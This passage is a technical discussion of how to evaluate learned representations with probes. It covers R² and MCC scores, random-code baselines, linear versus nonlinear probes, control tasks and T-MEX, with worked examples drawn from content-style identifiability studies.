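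| 0.75 | no | no | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.75 | yes | no | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.05 |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |

Content scores are high in all four settings, and the linear probe does almost as well as kernel ridge, probably helped by the gentle mixing. Style scores rise from 0.07 to 0.80, partly because correlated content leaves spare capacity in the code and partly, in the last row, because content predicts style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude from these results that the encoder block-identifies content in every setting.

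Content and style are independent in the first row, so an ideal code would have a style score of 0. The measured score is 0.07, with a standard error of only about 0.003 on more than 20,000 held-out samples. The code must therefore contain a trace of style, in a nonlinear form that the linear probe misses.

The content scores are harder to judge because each entry summarises five variables and three training runs. An entry of 0.98 ± 0.03 could come from runs that scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94. If the content score is a plain average over the variables, the 0.94 could come from four variables at 1.00 and one at 0.70. There is no sign of this in the table, but the table can't rule it out. Anyone repeating the experiment could check by printing all fifteen scores.

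Three runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If scores vary roughly normally between runs, the 95 per cent interval for a mean of three extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. For the style score of 0.06 ± 0.05, the interval runs from below zero to about 0.18, and more runs would narrow it.

What a repeated run tests depends on what changes between runs. Changing the encoder's initial weights tests whether training is reliable on one problem, while changing the mixing network or covariance matrix tests whether the method works across problems. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say only that they used three random seeds, so anyone repeating the test should report which parts each seed controls.

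### Codes with known faults

A researcher who gets a low score from a trained encoder cannot tell whether the encoder or the test is at fault. In work published in August 2026, Joshi and colleagues removed this ambiguity by not training encoders. They sampled the latent variables and computed every code from them with a formula, so they knew in advance which information each code contained. Most of their experiments used five latent variables and averaged the results over five seeds.

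One study compared R² with several other scores, including the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It found that, of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 relied on MCC and 9 on R².

The simplest fault is a missing variable. Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent variables and built codes that kept only some of them, rescaled but otherwise unchanged. R² rose by about 0.1 for each variable kept, so a code with seven of them scored about 0.7. MCC, which ignores unmatched variables, was 1 for every code, even one that kept a single variable. When the variables were correlated, R² fell more slowly as variables were dropped, because the probe could partly predict the missing variables from the ones kept.

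A code can leave out a variable without losing information. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with one resistor, described by its temperature, resistance, current and voltage. The resistance depends on the temperature, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so a code that contains only temperature and current is enough to determine all four.

R² handled one form of this redundancy correctly. When one of the ten variables was the cube of another, leaving it out kept the score near 1. But R² fell when the omitted variable depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no existing metric detects this second form of redundancy.

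That conclusion is too strong for R² in general, because the ideal probe would score 1. The problem is the probe used in the experiment, and it is unclear which probe that was. Joshi and colleagues define R² as the score of a linear regression, both in their main text and in their list of metrics, but they refer to a nonlinear probe when they discuss omitted variables and random codes.

A linear probe would explain the result. If two independent variables have mean zero, their product is uncorrelated with both of them, so a linear probe given the two variables scores 0 on the product. If the other nine variables score 1, the average over all ten is 0.9, the same as for a real loss of information. The average for the test with the cube doesn't show which probe was used, because a linear probe predicts the cube of a standard normal variable with an R² of 0.6, which would still give an average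 of 0.96. The score for the cube alone would have settled it, since a linear probe would score 0.6 and a good nonlinear one close to 1.

Every reported R² should come with the probe's type, settings and number of training samples. The 2021 experiment does this, with separate tables for kernel ridge and linear regression.

### Long codes and small samples

Extra coordinates can lower the measured R² even when the code retains all the information about the latent variables. In one of the constructed codes, the first five coordinates were invertible functions of the five latent variables, one each, and the remaining coordinates were nonlinear mixtures of several variables. The first five coordinates determine all the latent variables, so the ideal R² is 1 however many coordinates follow. Yet the measured R² collapsed as Joshi and colleagues added more mixtures. Adding coordinates that copied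 single variables did not lower it.

A low score on a long code is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. One way to check is to fit the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training samples. If the score is still rising when all the samples are used, it is probably an underestimate, and more samples or a better probe should raise it.

MCC has a different problem with long codes, because it matches each variable to only one coordinate. If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, for example, the two numbers together determine the angle, but neither does alone. In the experiments, the code always determined every variable, yet MCC was about 0.85 when each variable occupied two coordinates and about 0.65 when each occupied ten.

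MCC is steadier than R² in small samples. It settled by about 100 samples in most of the experiments. R² needed around 500 when the code was a nonlinear function of the latent variables, and with 50 samples its standard deviation across runs was about 0.35. However, MCC can still give false positives, as it does with random codes.

### Random codes as a baseline

Suppose a code consists of random numbers that have nothing to do with the observations. Its true correlation with every latent variable is zero, but in a sample of size n the measured correlations typically differ from zero by about 1/√n. For each latent variable, MCC can choose among m coordinates, so it collects the largest of these accidents. Joshi and colleagues estimate the resulting score as roughly

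√(2 ln m / n).

They report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise when the code had half as many coordinates as samples. R² stayed near 0 at every ratio of coordinates to samples (m/n) they tried. They advise against trusting MCC when m/n exceeds 0.1, so a language model with 4,096 coordinates would need more than 40,000 samples.

A random code's score depends on the number of samples as well as the ratio of coordinates to samples. The formula gives 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but only 0.11 for 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples, although the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. The researchers list 0.48 as the predicted value beside their observed 0.83, so the observed score probably comes from a very small sample.

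Even for such a sample, 0.83 is surprisingly high. The squared correlation between two independent samples of size n averages 1/(n − 1), so the expected MCC of a random code with m coordinates cannot exceed √(m/(n − 1)), which is 0.73 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples. The score may be higher because the correlations were computed on only the held-out fifth of the samples. Random codes do get inflated MCC scores, and the best way to measure the inflation in a particular study is to score random codes with the same number of coordinates on the same number of samples.

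Computing R² on held-out data guards against this inflation. An unpenalised linear regression on 500 random coordinates and 800 training samples explains about 63 per cent of the variance in its training data by chance alone. On new data, these chance fits become errors, and the expected R² is about −1.7. A well-tuned penalty shrinks the predictions towards the mean and brings the held-out score close to 0. Some software replaces negative scores with 0, which would hide the overfitting, so it is better to report them unchanged.

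In a regression test, a random code is mainly a check on the procedure. If it scores well above 0, the held-out data have probably leaked into the training data. A random code is easy for a trained encoder to beat, though. The same encoder with its initial random weights is a more demanding baseline, because even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input. Training should raise the content scores above this baseline and lower the style scores below it.

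### Checking the probe before using it

Before probing a trained encoder, a researcher can run the complete procedure on a few constructed codes, which are computed directly from the true latent variables. The table lists the scores to expect for five content and five style variables, all independent.

| Constructed code | Average content R² | Average style R² | Likely cause of a different result |
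|---|---|---|---|
| The true content c | 1 | 0 | a programming error, or too few samples |
| c multiplied by a random invertible matrix | 1 | 0 | poor scaling, or too large a penalty |
| c passed through an invertible network | 1 | 0 | too rigid a probe, or too few samples |
| c without c₅ | 0.8, with 0 for c₅ | 0 | content variables that are not independent |
| c with s₁ appended | 1 | 0.2, with 1 for s₁ | a style probe too weak to find style |
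| Random numbers | 0 or slightly below | 0 or slightly below | held-out samples in the training data |

The invertible network in the third row can have the same design as the mixing network above, with five inputs instead of ten. A linear probe should score below 1 on this row if the network transforms the content in a strongly nonlinear way. If content and style are dependent, the expected style score in the first three rows is the score from predicting style from the true content, instead of 0.

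We can use the same approach to find the smallest leak the test can detect, by adding a little style to one coordinate, so that it becomes c₅ + εs₁, and increasing ε until the score for s₁ clearly exceeds its sampling error. At ε = 0.1, the ideal score for s₁ is 0.01. With 200 held-out samples, the standard error is about 0.014, which is too large to detect the leak. With 20,480 samples, it falls to about 0.0014, which is small enough.

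## Choosing between a linear and a nonlinear probe

A probe can detect only relationships that its function family can express, so the choice of probe determines which claim a score can support. Block-identifiability allows the code ĉ to be any invertible function of the content c, which calls for a nonlinear probe. Affine identifiability allows only ĉ = Ac + b and is usually tested with linear regression, as in the simulations in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma et al., 2021).

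Linear functions are a special case of nonlinear ones, so an ideal nonlinear probe never scores lower than a linear one. A high linear score therefore shows that the code contains the content and that the content is almost a linear function of the code. A low linear score rules out affine recovery but not block-identifiability.

### Three codes

Suppose content is a single standard normal variable c and the code is c³. The code is invertible, so it block-identifies content. (The cube root is not smooth at 0, so the code fails the stricter definition that requires a diffeomorphism.) The best linear prediction of c is 0.2ĉ, which gives 0.2 when c = 1, 1.6 when c = 2 and 5.4 when c = 3. Its R² is the squared correlation,

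E[c⁴]² / (E[c²] · E[c⁶]) = 3² / (1 × 15) = 0.6.

If a representation encodes the content c as c³, a probe that takes the cube root gets an R-squared of 1. A linear probe's score depends on the distribution of c, and is 0.84 when c is uniform between −1 and 1.

Suppose c is an angle, uniform between −π and π, with the code (cos c, sin c). The best linear probe predicts 2 sin c, with an R² of 6/π² ≈ 0.61. For an angle of 170 degrees, it predicts about 20 degrees. The arctangent recovers the angle exactly, so the ideal nonlinear score is 1. A continuous probe cannot reach that score, because the angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees while the code barely changes. If the probe's predictions move smoothly from one extreme to the other over a 10-degree band around this jump, R² falls by 10/360, or about 0.03. With cos c and sin c as the targets, there is no jump, and even a linear probe scores 1.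 Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, note that an object's pose has this kind of curved geometry, so a good representation of it need not be linear in the angle.

By contrast, no probe scores above 0 on the code c² when c is standard normal, because the code loses the sign.

| Code ĉ | Distribution of content | Linear R² | Ideal nonlinear R² | Block-identifies content |
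|---|---|---|---|---|
| c³ | standard normal | 0.60 | 1 | yes |
| (cos c, sin c) | uniform angle | 0.61 | 1 | yes |
| c² | standard normal | 0 | 0 | no |
| c² | uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.94 | 1 | yes |
| (c₁, c₂) turned into a spiral | two independent standard normals | 0.01 | 1 | yes |

The spiral in the last row rotates each point (c₁, c₂) about the origin by an angle of π radians times its distance from the origin. This map is smooth and invertible, but a linear probe recovers almost nothing about the original point. If a code contained two style variables in this form, a linear probe would miss nearly all of the style information. A low style score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that style is absent, so the style probe should be nonlinear even when a linear probe is enough for content.

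If the code and content have the same number of coordinates, a linear score of exactly 1 for every content variable establishes affine identifiability. The probe gives c = Aĉ + b with a square matrix A, which is invertible as long as no content variable is a linear function of the others. Solving for ĉ then gives an affine function of content alone. This argument fails when the code has more coordinates than the content. For example, a linear probe predicts c from the code (c, c³) with a score of 1, but linear regression from c back to the two coordinates has an average score of only 0.8. Claiming affine identifiability for a longer code therefore requires linear regressions in both directions.

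### Theorems that guarantee affine recovery

A linear probe is the right test where theory guarantees a linear relationship. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives such a guarantee for models in which the probability of an answer y given an input x is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a learned vector for the answer. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

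For any two answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

(g(y_A) − g(y_B))ᵀ f(x).

If two trained models always give the same probabilities, these log-ratios are also equal. If the representation has M coordinates, we can collect M such equations into L′ᵀf′(x) = L*ᵀf*(x). When L′ and L* are both invertible, each representation is an invertible linear map of the other. This invertibility requirement, called the diversity condition, needs at least M + 1 possible answers, so a ten-class classifier can meet it only if its representation has at most nine coordinates.

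As Reizinger and colleagues stress, the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true latent variables. If both models encode hue, a regression from one to the other can score 1 whether or not hue is a true latent variable. To relate a representation to the true variables, we must assume that the true probabilities have the same form as the model's. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) makes this assumption for classification, with the true class probabilities depending on a linear function W*z of the latent variables z. Even then, the guarantee covers only the part of z that affects the class. If two linear combinations of five latent variables determine the class, a linear probe for anything else may fail.

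Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, contrastive learning recovers the true latent variables up to an affine transformation. Their main theorem assumes that the variables are uniformly distributed on a sphere and that the second view is drawn from a distribution centred on the first, with density proportional to exp(κ zᵀz̃). With unlimited negative examples, InfoNCE measures how well the model's distribution, proportional to exp(h(z)ᵀh(z̃)/τ), matches the true one. At the optimum the two are equal, so h, which maps the true latents to the learned representation, preserves the dot product of every pair of points up to a constant factor. It must therefore be a rotation or reflection, possibly with rescaling. Another theorem covers boxes and other convex regions, where recovery is affine if the loss uses the same distance measure as the distribution of the second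 view.

Views that share content exactly fall outside both theorems, which let the second view land anywhere in the latent space. For the content-style setup, a high linear score is therefore an empirical finding, and theory gives no reason to count a low one as a failure. (In the 2021 simulation of content and style, the linear content scores were at least 0.97 anyway.)

In simulations with ten latent variables, the linear R² was 0.994 when all the assumptions held and between 0.981 and 0.999 when some failed. Linear regression on the raw observations already scored between 0.62 and 0.68, so a linear score of 0.7 would have been little better than using no encoder. The scores dropped sharply when the latent variables were more concentrated than the distribution of the second view, because related and unrelated pairs then look alike.

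Later work extended affine recovery to other training methods. Reizinger and colleagues prove it for classification with a cross-entropy loss, provided the latent variables cluster around class centres on a sphere. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, prove it for methods that predict the representation of later observations. They also point out that mutual information between views does not change under invertible transformations. Maximising it therefore gives no reason to expect a linear code and does not justify a linear probe.

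*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) shows why a training objective might favour linear codes. LeJEPA pulls the codes of two views together while keeping the distribution of codes close to a standard normal. The paper's theorem assumes independent standard normal latent variables, each with correlation ρ between the views. Any function of these variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree k has correlation ρᵏ between views. Higher-degree parts are less correlated, so any nonlinearity in the code makes the views agree less.

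The code c³ shows the effect. Its linear part accounts for 60 per cent of its variance (the linear R² found above), and its cubic part accounts for the other 40 per cent. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between the two views' codes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.729 ≈ 0.83. A linear code reaches 0.9, so it scores better on the objective.

The same paper proves a converse. If the latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise, this objective guarantees linear recovery only when they are Gaussian. For other distributions, the best-aligned code is a monotonic but possibly nonlinear function of a latent variable. The earlier result for uniform variables still holds because Zimmermann and colleagues use a different objective, which matches the distribution of the second view. Anyone who cites an affine theorem to justify a linear probe should therefore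 check its assumptions about both the latent variables and the loss.

Even when the assumptions hold, training may not reach the optimum. In a simulation with 128 Gaussian latent variables, LeJEPA had a linear R² of 0.9999, while InfoNCE scored 0.57, below the 0.74 for the raw observations. Klindt and colleagues attribute InfoNCE's low score to the fixed width of its similarity function, although the same width worked for some smaller numbers of variables. A nonlinear probe on the same codes could show whether the information was missing or encoded nonlinearly.

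### When the match is only approximate

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires two models to have exactly the same output probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models' representations can be far from linearly related even when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is arbitrarily small.

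Their construction works in two dimensions with four classes. Suppose one model places classes A, B, C and D at north, east, south and west on a circle of radius 1, and encodes every picture as the position of its class. A second model swaps A and B. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because A and C are opposite each other in the first model but not in the second. If the classes are equally common, the best linear regression from one set of codes to the other has an R² of 0.5.

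If the answer vectors point in the same directions but have length 10, both models give the correct class a probability of about 0.9999, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.0005. The models differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.0001 among the wrong classes. Lengthening the answer vectors further brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but the codes do not change and the linear R² stays at 0.5.

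Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some classifiers performed similarly well but had dissimilar representations, so a low classification loss is not evidence that a representation is linear in any variable. They also define a stricter distance between models, based on how differences in log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers, that limits how dissimilar the representations can be. This distance is sensitive to the small probabilities that the KL divergence almost ignores. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends this work with definitions that allow an error tolerance and results for intermediate layers.

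Linear readability can change even when a model's predictions stay the same. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes adding coordinates to an image classifier's representation without changing its output. These coordinates contained information about which transformation the image had undergone. On CIFAR-10, they raised the accuracy of a probe for the transformation from 59.48 to 79.07 per cent, while the same number of random coordinates had no effect. This is compatible with the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, because a classifier that ignores some coordinates violates the theorem's diversity condition.

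Under other objectives, small errors do less damage. For LeJEPA with Gaussian latent variables, Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

δ is the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and ε measures how far the covariance matrix of the codes is from the identity. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the squared error is at most about 0.12. For ten latent variables with variance 1, the average linear R² is then at least 0.988. But if the views are nearly identical, with ρ = 0.99, the same δ raises the bound on the squared error to about 1.8, which guarantees an average R² of only 0.82.

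### How powerful should the probe be?

Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. A linear probe misses information that the representation encodes nonlinearly, but a flexible nonlinear probe may score well by doing computation that the encoder did not do. For example, if the mixing function is invertible, the raw pixels determine every latent variable, so an ideal nonlinear probe on the pixels has an R² of 1 without any encoder.

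In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) trained neural-network probes on photographs of a robot arm. Informativeness, defined as one minus the prediction error, was 0.99 for both the raw pixels and the codes of a variational autoencoder. A high content score from a powerful probe therefore does not show that the encoder improved on its input. In a test of block-identifiability, evidence of improvement has to come from a shorter code or the exclusion of style.

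*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the improvement in prediction that a given family of predictors gains from seeing the code. If the family consists of linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target. If the family includes every function, the same calculation gives the R² of the ideal nonlinear probe. Neither score is a flawed version of the other, because each measures the information that a different family of predictors can use.

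Processing cannot increase Shannon's mutual information, but it can increase usable information. An encrypted message determines the original text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it learns nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable to that reader, and an encoder can do the same for a linear probe. In the simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues, a linear probe scored 0.67 on the observations and 0.99 on the trained encoder's codes, although the encoder could not add any information.

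Powerful probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information by a term that grows with the complexity of the predictors and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. For a code with 50 coordinates, a linear probe has 51 coefficients per target, while a cubic polynomial has 23,426, far more than a few thousand samples can determine without a regularization penalty.

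### Control tasks and the replies to them

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

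A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored almost the same on the real task, 97.3 per cent, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

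Control tasks don't carry over directly to continuous latent variables. If every object gets its own random number, any probe, however flexible, scores about 0 on held-out objects. One could instead divide the range of object widths into 100 intervals and give each interval a random number. A flexible probe could learn these numbers from a few hundred objects per interval and predict them for new objects, whereas a linear probe would score close to 0.

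But if the code is exactly the true width, the flexible probe scores close to 1 on both the real and the control task, so its selectivity is about 0 even though the code is perfect. Selectivity reflects the probe and the ease of the task, so a low value is not evidence against block-identifiability.

Critics of control tasks in language research raised related objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random tasks are unlike natural language, since a word such as "love" always gets the same label, and that the best model for them simply memorises. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels given the representation, which penalises both errors and complicated probes. According to the paper, this measure does not require tuning the probe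 for selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. A probe based on prompting a language model had 74.48 per cent accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This gap made it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. That assumption can fail, as in the example of the true width, where a code that determines the interval also determines the random number attached to it.

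Researchers still use control tasks, but they now sometimes design them around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, so position alone did not explain their scores. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, low selectivity means that the source of a probe's success is unclear.

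### Scores across a range of probes

Instead of choosing one level of flexibility, researchers can report how the score changes as the probe becomes more flexible. *DCI-ES* does this with a measure called explicitness. One trains probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T on the same code and plots the held-out loss of each. If A is the area between this curve and the code's lowest loss, up to the capacity that reaches it, then

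E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the loss from guessing the mean and ℓ* is the best loss possible.

Suppose three probes with capacities 1, 2 and 3 are trained on the code c³ and leave 40, 10 and 0 per cent of the variance of c unexplained. The area is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 and the denominator is 1, so the explicitness E is 0.70. If another code contains c with added noise and every probe leaves 20 per cent unexplained, E is 1 because more capacity brings no improvement. The noisy code scores higher because it is easier to use, even though it contains less information about c. A code of random numbers also gets an E of 1, since no probe improves on the weakest one. Explicitness therefore means little unless it is reported with the lowest loss the probes reach.

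Explicitness also depends on how one counts probe capacity. If the three probes had capacities of 1, 10 and 100, the same losses would give an explicitness of 0.86 instead of 0.70. Eastwood and colleagues compared linear and logarithmic scales in *DCI-ES* and found that the ranking of representations stayed mostly the same. Explicitness varies with the type of probe too. Linearly mixed latent variables scored 1.0 with neural-network probes, the simplest of which is linear, but 0.72 with random forests on the robot-arm data. The trees in a random forest split on one coordinate at a time, so they need many splits to undo a rotation.

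According to *DCI-ES*, if the weakest probe is linear and both informativeness and explicitness are 1, the code identifies the latent variables up to an invertible linear map. This holds only when the code has no extra coordinates, since the code (c₁, c₂, s) also scores 1 on both measures for content, even though it includes style.

Explicitness is most useful for predicting how well simple models will perform on top of a representation. Across 30 representations of the robot-arm images, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the average performance of linear models on 14 further tasks. A large gap between the linear and nonlinear scores is a practical problem for someone who plans to use simple models, even if the representation block-identifies content perfectly.

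### Reading the two scores together

The best practice for a block-identifiability claim is to report both linear and nonlinear R-squared scores for each content variable, using the same held-out samples. The nonlinear score tests whether the code contains the variable, and the linear score shows how well a linear function can recover it. A high score from either probe doesn't rule out that the code also contains style.

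| Linear score | Nonlinear score | What one can say about content | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | The code contains the content in a nearly linear form. This supports affine recovery if theory predicts it. | Style, and the reverse linear regression if the code is longer than the content |
| low | high | The code contains the content in a bent form. This is compatible with block-identifiability but not with affine recovery. | Style, and whether the intended use requires a linear code |
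| high | low | The linear score stands. An ideal nonlinear probe could not score lower, so the fitted one is faulty. | The nonlinear probe's bandwidth, penalty and sample size |
| low | low | Neither probe found the content. The code may have lost it, or the nonlinear probe may be too weak. | The same probe on constructed codes, and whether more samples raise its score |

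## Reading the style score when content and style are dependent

A good content code should have a low style score only when content and style are independent. If tall objects tend to be red, a probe can use height to help predict hue, even from a code that contains only shape. A high style score may then come from this dependence in the data rather than from a fault in the encoder.

### The style score of a perfect code

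Suppose content is a single variable c and style is s = 2c + e, where c and e are independent with variance 1. The code is ĉ = h(c) for an invertible h, so it block-identifies content, and changing an object's style while keeping its content does not change the code. An ideal probe recovers c from the code and predicts 2c, missing only e. The variance of s is 4 + 1 = 5 and the probe explains 4 of it, so the style score is 0.8 even though no style leaks into the code.

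In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao and colleagues derive the general formula for s = ac + e:

R²(s from ĉ) = [a² Var(c) / (a² Var(c) + Var(e))] · R²(c from ĉ).

The style score is the content score multiplied by the fraction, which is the share of style's variance that comes from content. If the content score in the example were 0.9, the style score would be 0.72. If Var(e) were 0.01, a perfect code would get a style score of 0.998, and if Var(e) were 400, it would get 0.01, even though the code is equally free of style in both cases.

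The derivation splits the probe's best prediction into aE[c | ĉ] + E[e | ĉ] and drops the second term, which is zero if the code contains no information about e but need not be zero otherwise. The formula therefore gives the score of a code without leakage, and a code with leakage can score higher or lower. If style depends nonlinearly on content, a perfect code's score is Var(E[s | c]) / Var(s), the R² of an ideal regression of style on the true content. A code that depends on content alone cannot predict style better than content does, so a style score clearly above this baseline is evidence of leakage.

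A style score at or below the baseline is not evidence of a clean code. For example, the codes c + 0.1e and c − 0.1e equal 0.8c + 0.1s and 1.2c − 0.1s in terms of content and style. Both have a content score of 0.990, but the style score is 0.87 for the code that adds style and 0.71 for the code that subtracts it. The second code has a lower style score than a perfect code because subtracting style cancels part of the correlation with style that comes from content.

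### Two causes of a raised style score

In the synthetic experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the nonlinear style score rose from 0.06 to 0.37 when the variables within each block depended on one another, and to 0.80 when content also influenced style. They attribute each increase to a different cause, only one of which is harmless.

A high style score is harmless if it arises only because content predicts style. In the setting that scored 0.80, style is normally distributed around a linear function of content, so even a perfect code would predict much of it. The content score was 0.99, so by the formula a clean code would score 0.80 on style if content accounted for about 81 per cent of its variance. With several content variables, the formula applies to whichever combination of them affects the style variable. The score is the same whether content causes style or a third variable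 influences both.

Dependence between content and style cannot explain the score of 0.37, because the two are independent in that setting and a perfect code would score 0. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute the increase to spare capacity in the code, which arises because correlated content has a lower effective dimension. Style that fills this capacity is leakage, so the code does not meet their definition of block-identifiability, even though its content score is 0.98.

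The code had probably also lost some content. When latent variables are uncorrelated, their linear scores can add up to at most the number of code coordinates, which is five. If we decorrelate the variables within each block, an average linear style score of 0.37 means that the style scores add up to at least 0.37, and to more unless the style variables are almost copies of one another. The decorrelated content variables can then average at most 0.93, compared with the reported linear score of 0.97 for the original ones. The missing content must lie in directions that vary little and so barely affect the usual score.

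"Effective dimension" is a loose term here. Under Joshi and colleagues' stricter definition, it falls only if some variables are exact functions of others, so five correlated variables without such constraints still have five dimensions. The ideal code could then stretch the low-variance directions of content to fill every coordinate, which would leave no room for style. The leakage in this experiment therefore more likely comes from a failure to reach the optimum than from the optimum itself.

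The score of 0.80 may reflect both style leaking into the code and content predicting style. If the code captured 37 per cent of the part of style that content does not determine, as it did in the previous setting, content would need to explain only 68 per cent of style. With no leakage, content would need to explain 81 per cent. Regressing style on the true content would distinguish these cases. Training with a smaller code is another check, because removing spare coordinates should reduce leakage without changing content's contribution to the score, at least until the code becomes too small to hold the content.

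### A simulation with a deliberate fault

Yao and colleagues compared three codes in the simulation where they mixed hidden variables into a sound code. They simulated five causally related variables, Z₁ to Z₅. They produced one view from Z₁ and Z₂ and another from Z₁ and Z₃. The views share only Z₁, so Z₁ is content, Z₂ and Z₃ are style, and the encoder should return an invertible function of Z₁.

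Model A trained for 50,001 steps and model B for 51. Model C is model A's code with style mixed in by hand, as ĉ + 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃. The table shows averages over 50 simulated data sets, each with 4,096 observations. The scores of a perfect code follow from the simulation's coefficients, since Z₁ accounts for 9/12 of the variance of Z₂ and 16/20 of the variance of Z₃.

| Code | R², Z₁ (content) | R², Z₂ (style) | R², Z₃ (style) | T-MEX |
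|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect code (calculated) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | at most 0.10 expected |
| A, well trained | 0.998 | 0.752 | 0.800 | 0.12 |
| B, barely trained | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.871 | 1.18 |
| C, A with style mixed in | 0.939 | 0.542 | 0.663 | 2.00 |

Model A matches the perfect code almost exactly. Someone who expected low style scores would reject it, although it is the best of the three. Model B's style scores are above the baseline, which shows its leakage. Model C has a high content score and the lowest style scores, so by the usual reading it separates content from style better than model A, but T-MEX, a score Yao and colleagues propose for this purpose, ranks model C last.

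Model C's style scores fell because of the arbitrary sign of model A's code. The reported values are consistent with a model A code close to −Z₁. Adding 0.2Z₂ − 0.1Z₃ to −Z₁ gives theoretical scores of 0.94 for content and 0.54 and 0.66 for style, which match the table. If training had returned +Z₁, an equally good code, adding the same terms would have given 0.97 for content and raised the style scores to 0.86 and 0.84.

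The dependence formula shows that model C's code is not clean, but only to someone who knows the true relationships. A clean code with a content score of 0.94 would score 0.94 × 0.75 ≈ 0.70 on Z₂ and 0.75 on Z₃, well above the measured scores.

The fault also matters when the codes are used to estimate causal effects. Yao and colleagues used each code to estimate the effect of Z₄ on Z₅ while adjusting for Z₁, which influences both. The bias of the estimates followed T-MEX but had no clear relation to R². For the code −Z₁ with model C's corruption, linear adjustment overestimates the true effect of 1 by about 0.22. The error would be 0.5 without adjustment, so adjusting with a code whose content score is 0.94 removes little more than half of it.

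### How T-MEX works

T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity) counts the mismatches between the latent variables a code should depend on and those that statistical tests find it depends on.

The user begins with a table V with one row per latent variable and one column per block of the code. An entry is 1 if the block should depend on the variable and 0 otherwise. In the simulation, V has one column, with 1 for Z₁ and 0 for Z₂ and Z₃.

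For each entry, the user then tests the null hypothesis that the code block is independent of the latent variable given all the other latent variables. For Z₂, this means comparing observations with the same values of Z₁, Z₃, Z₄ and Z₅. A clean code is constant among such observations, however strongly Z₁ and Z₂ are correlated overall, but model C's code still changes with Z₂. The user enters 1 in a second table, Ŵ, if the test rejects independence, and 0 otherwise. T-MEX is the number of entries in which V and Ŵ differ. For model C, the tests rejected independence for all three variables, so Ŵ was (1, 1, 1). V was (1, 0, 0), which gave a score of 2.

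Even a perfect code will sometimes score above 0, because tests make errors. If each test wrongly rejects with probability at most α and correctly rejects with probability at least β, the expected score of a code that matches V satisfies

E[T-MEX] ≤ α · (number of 0s in V) + (1 − β) · (number of 1s in V).

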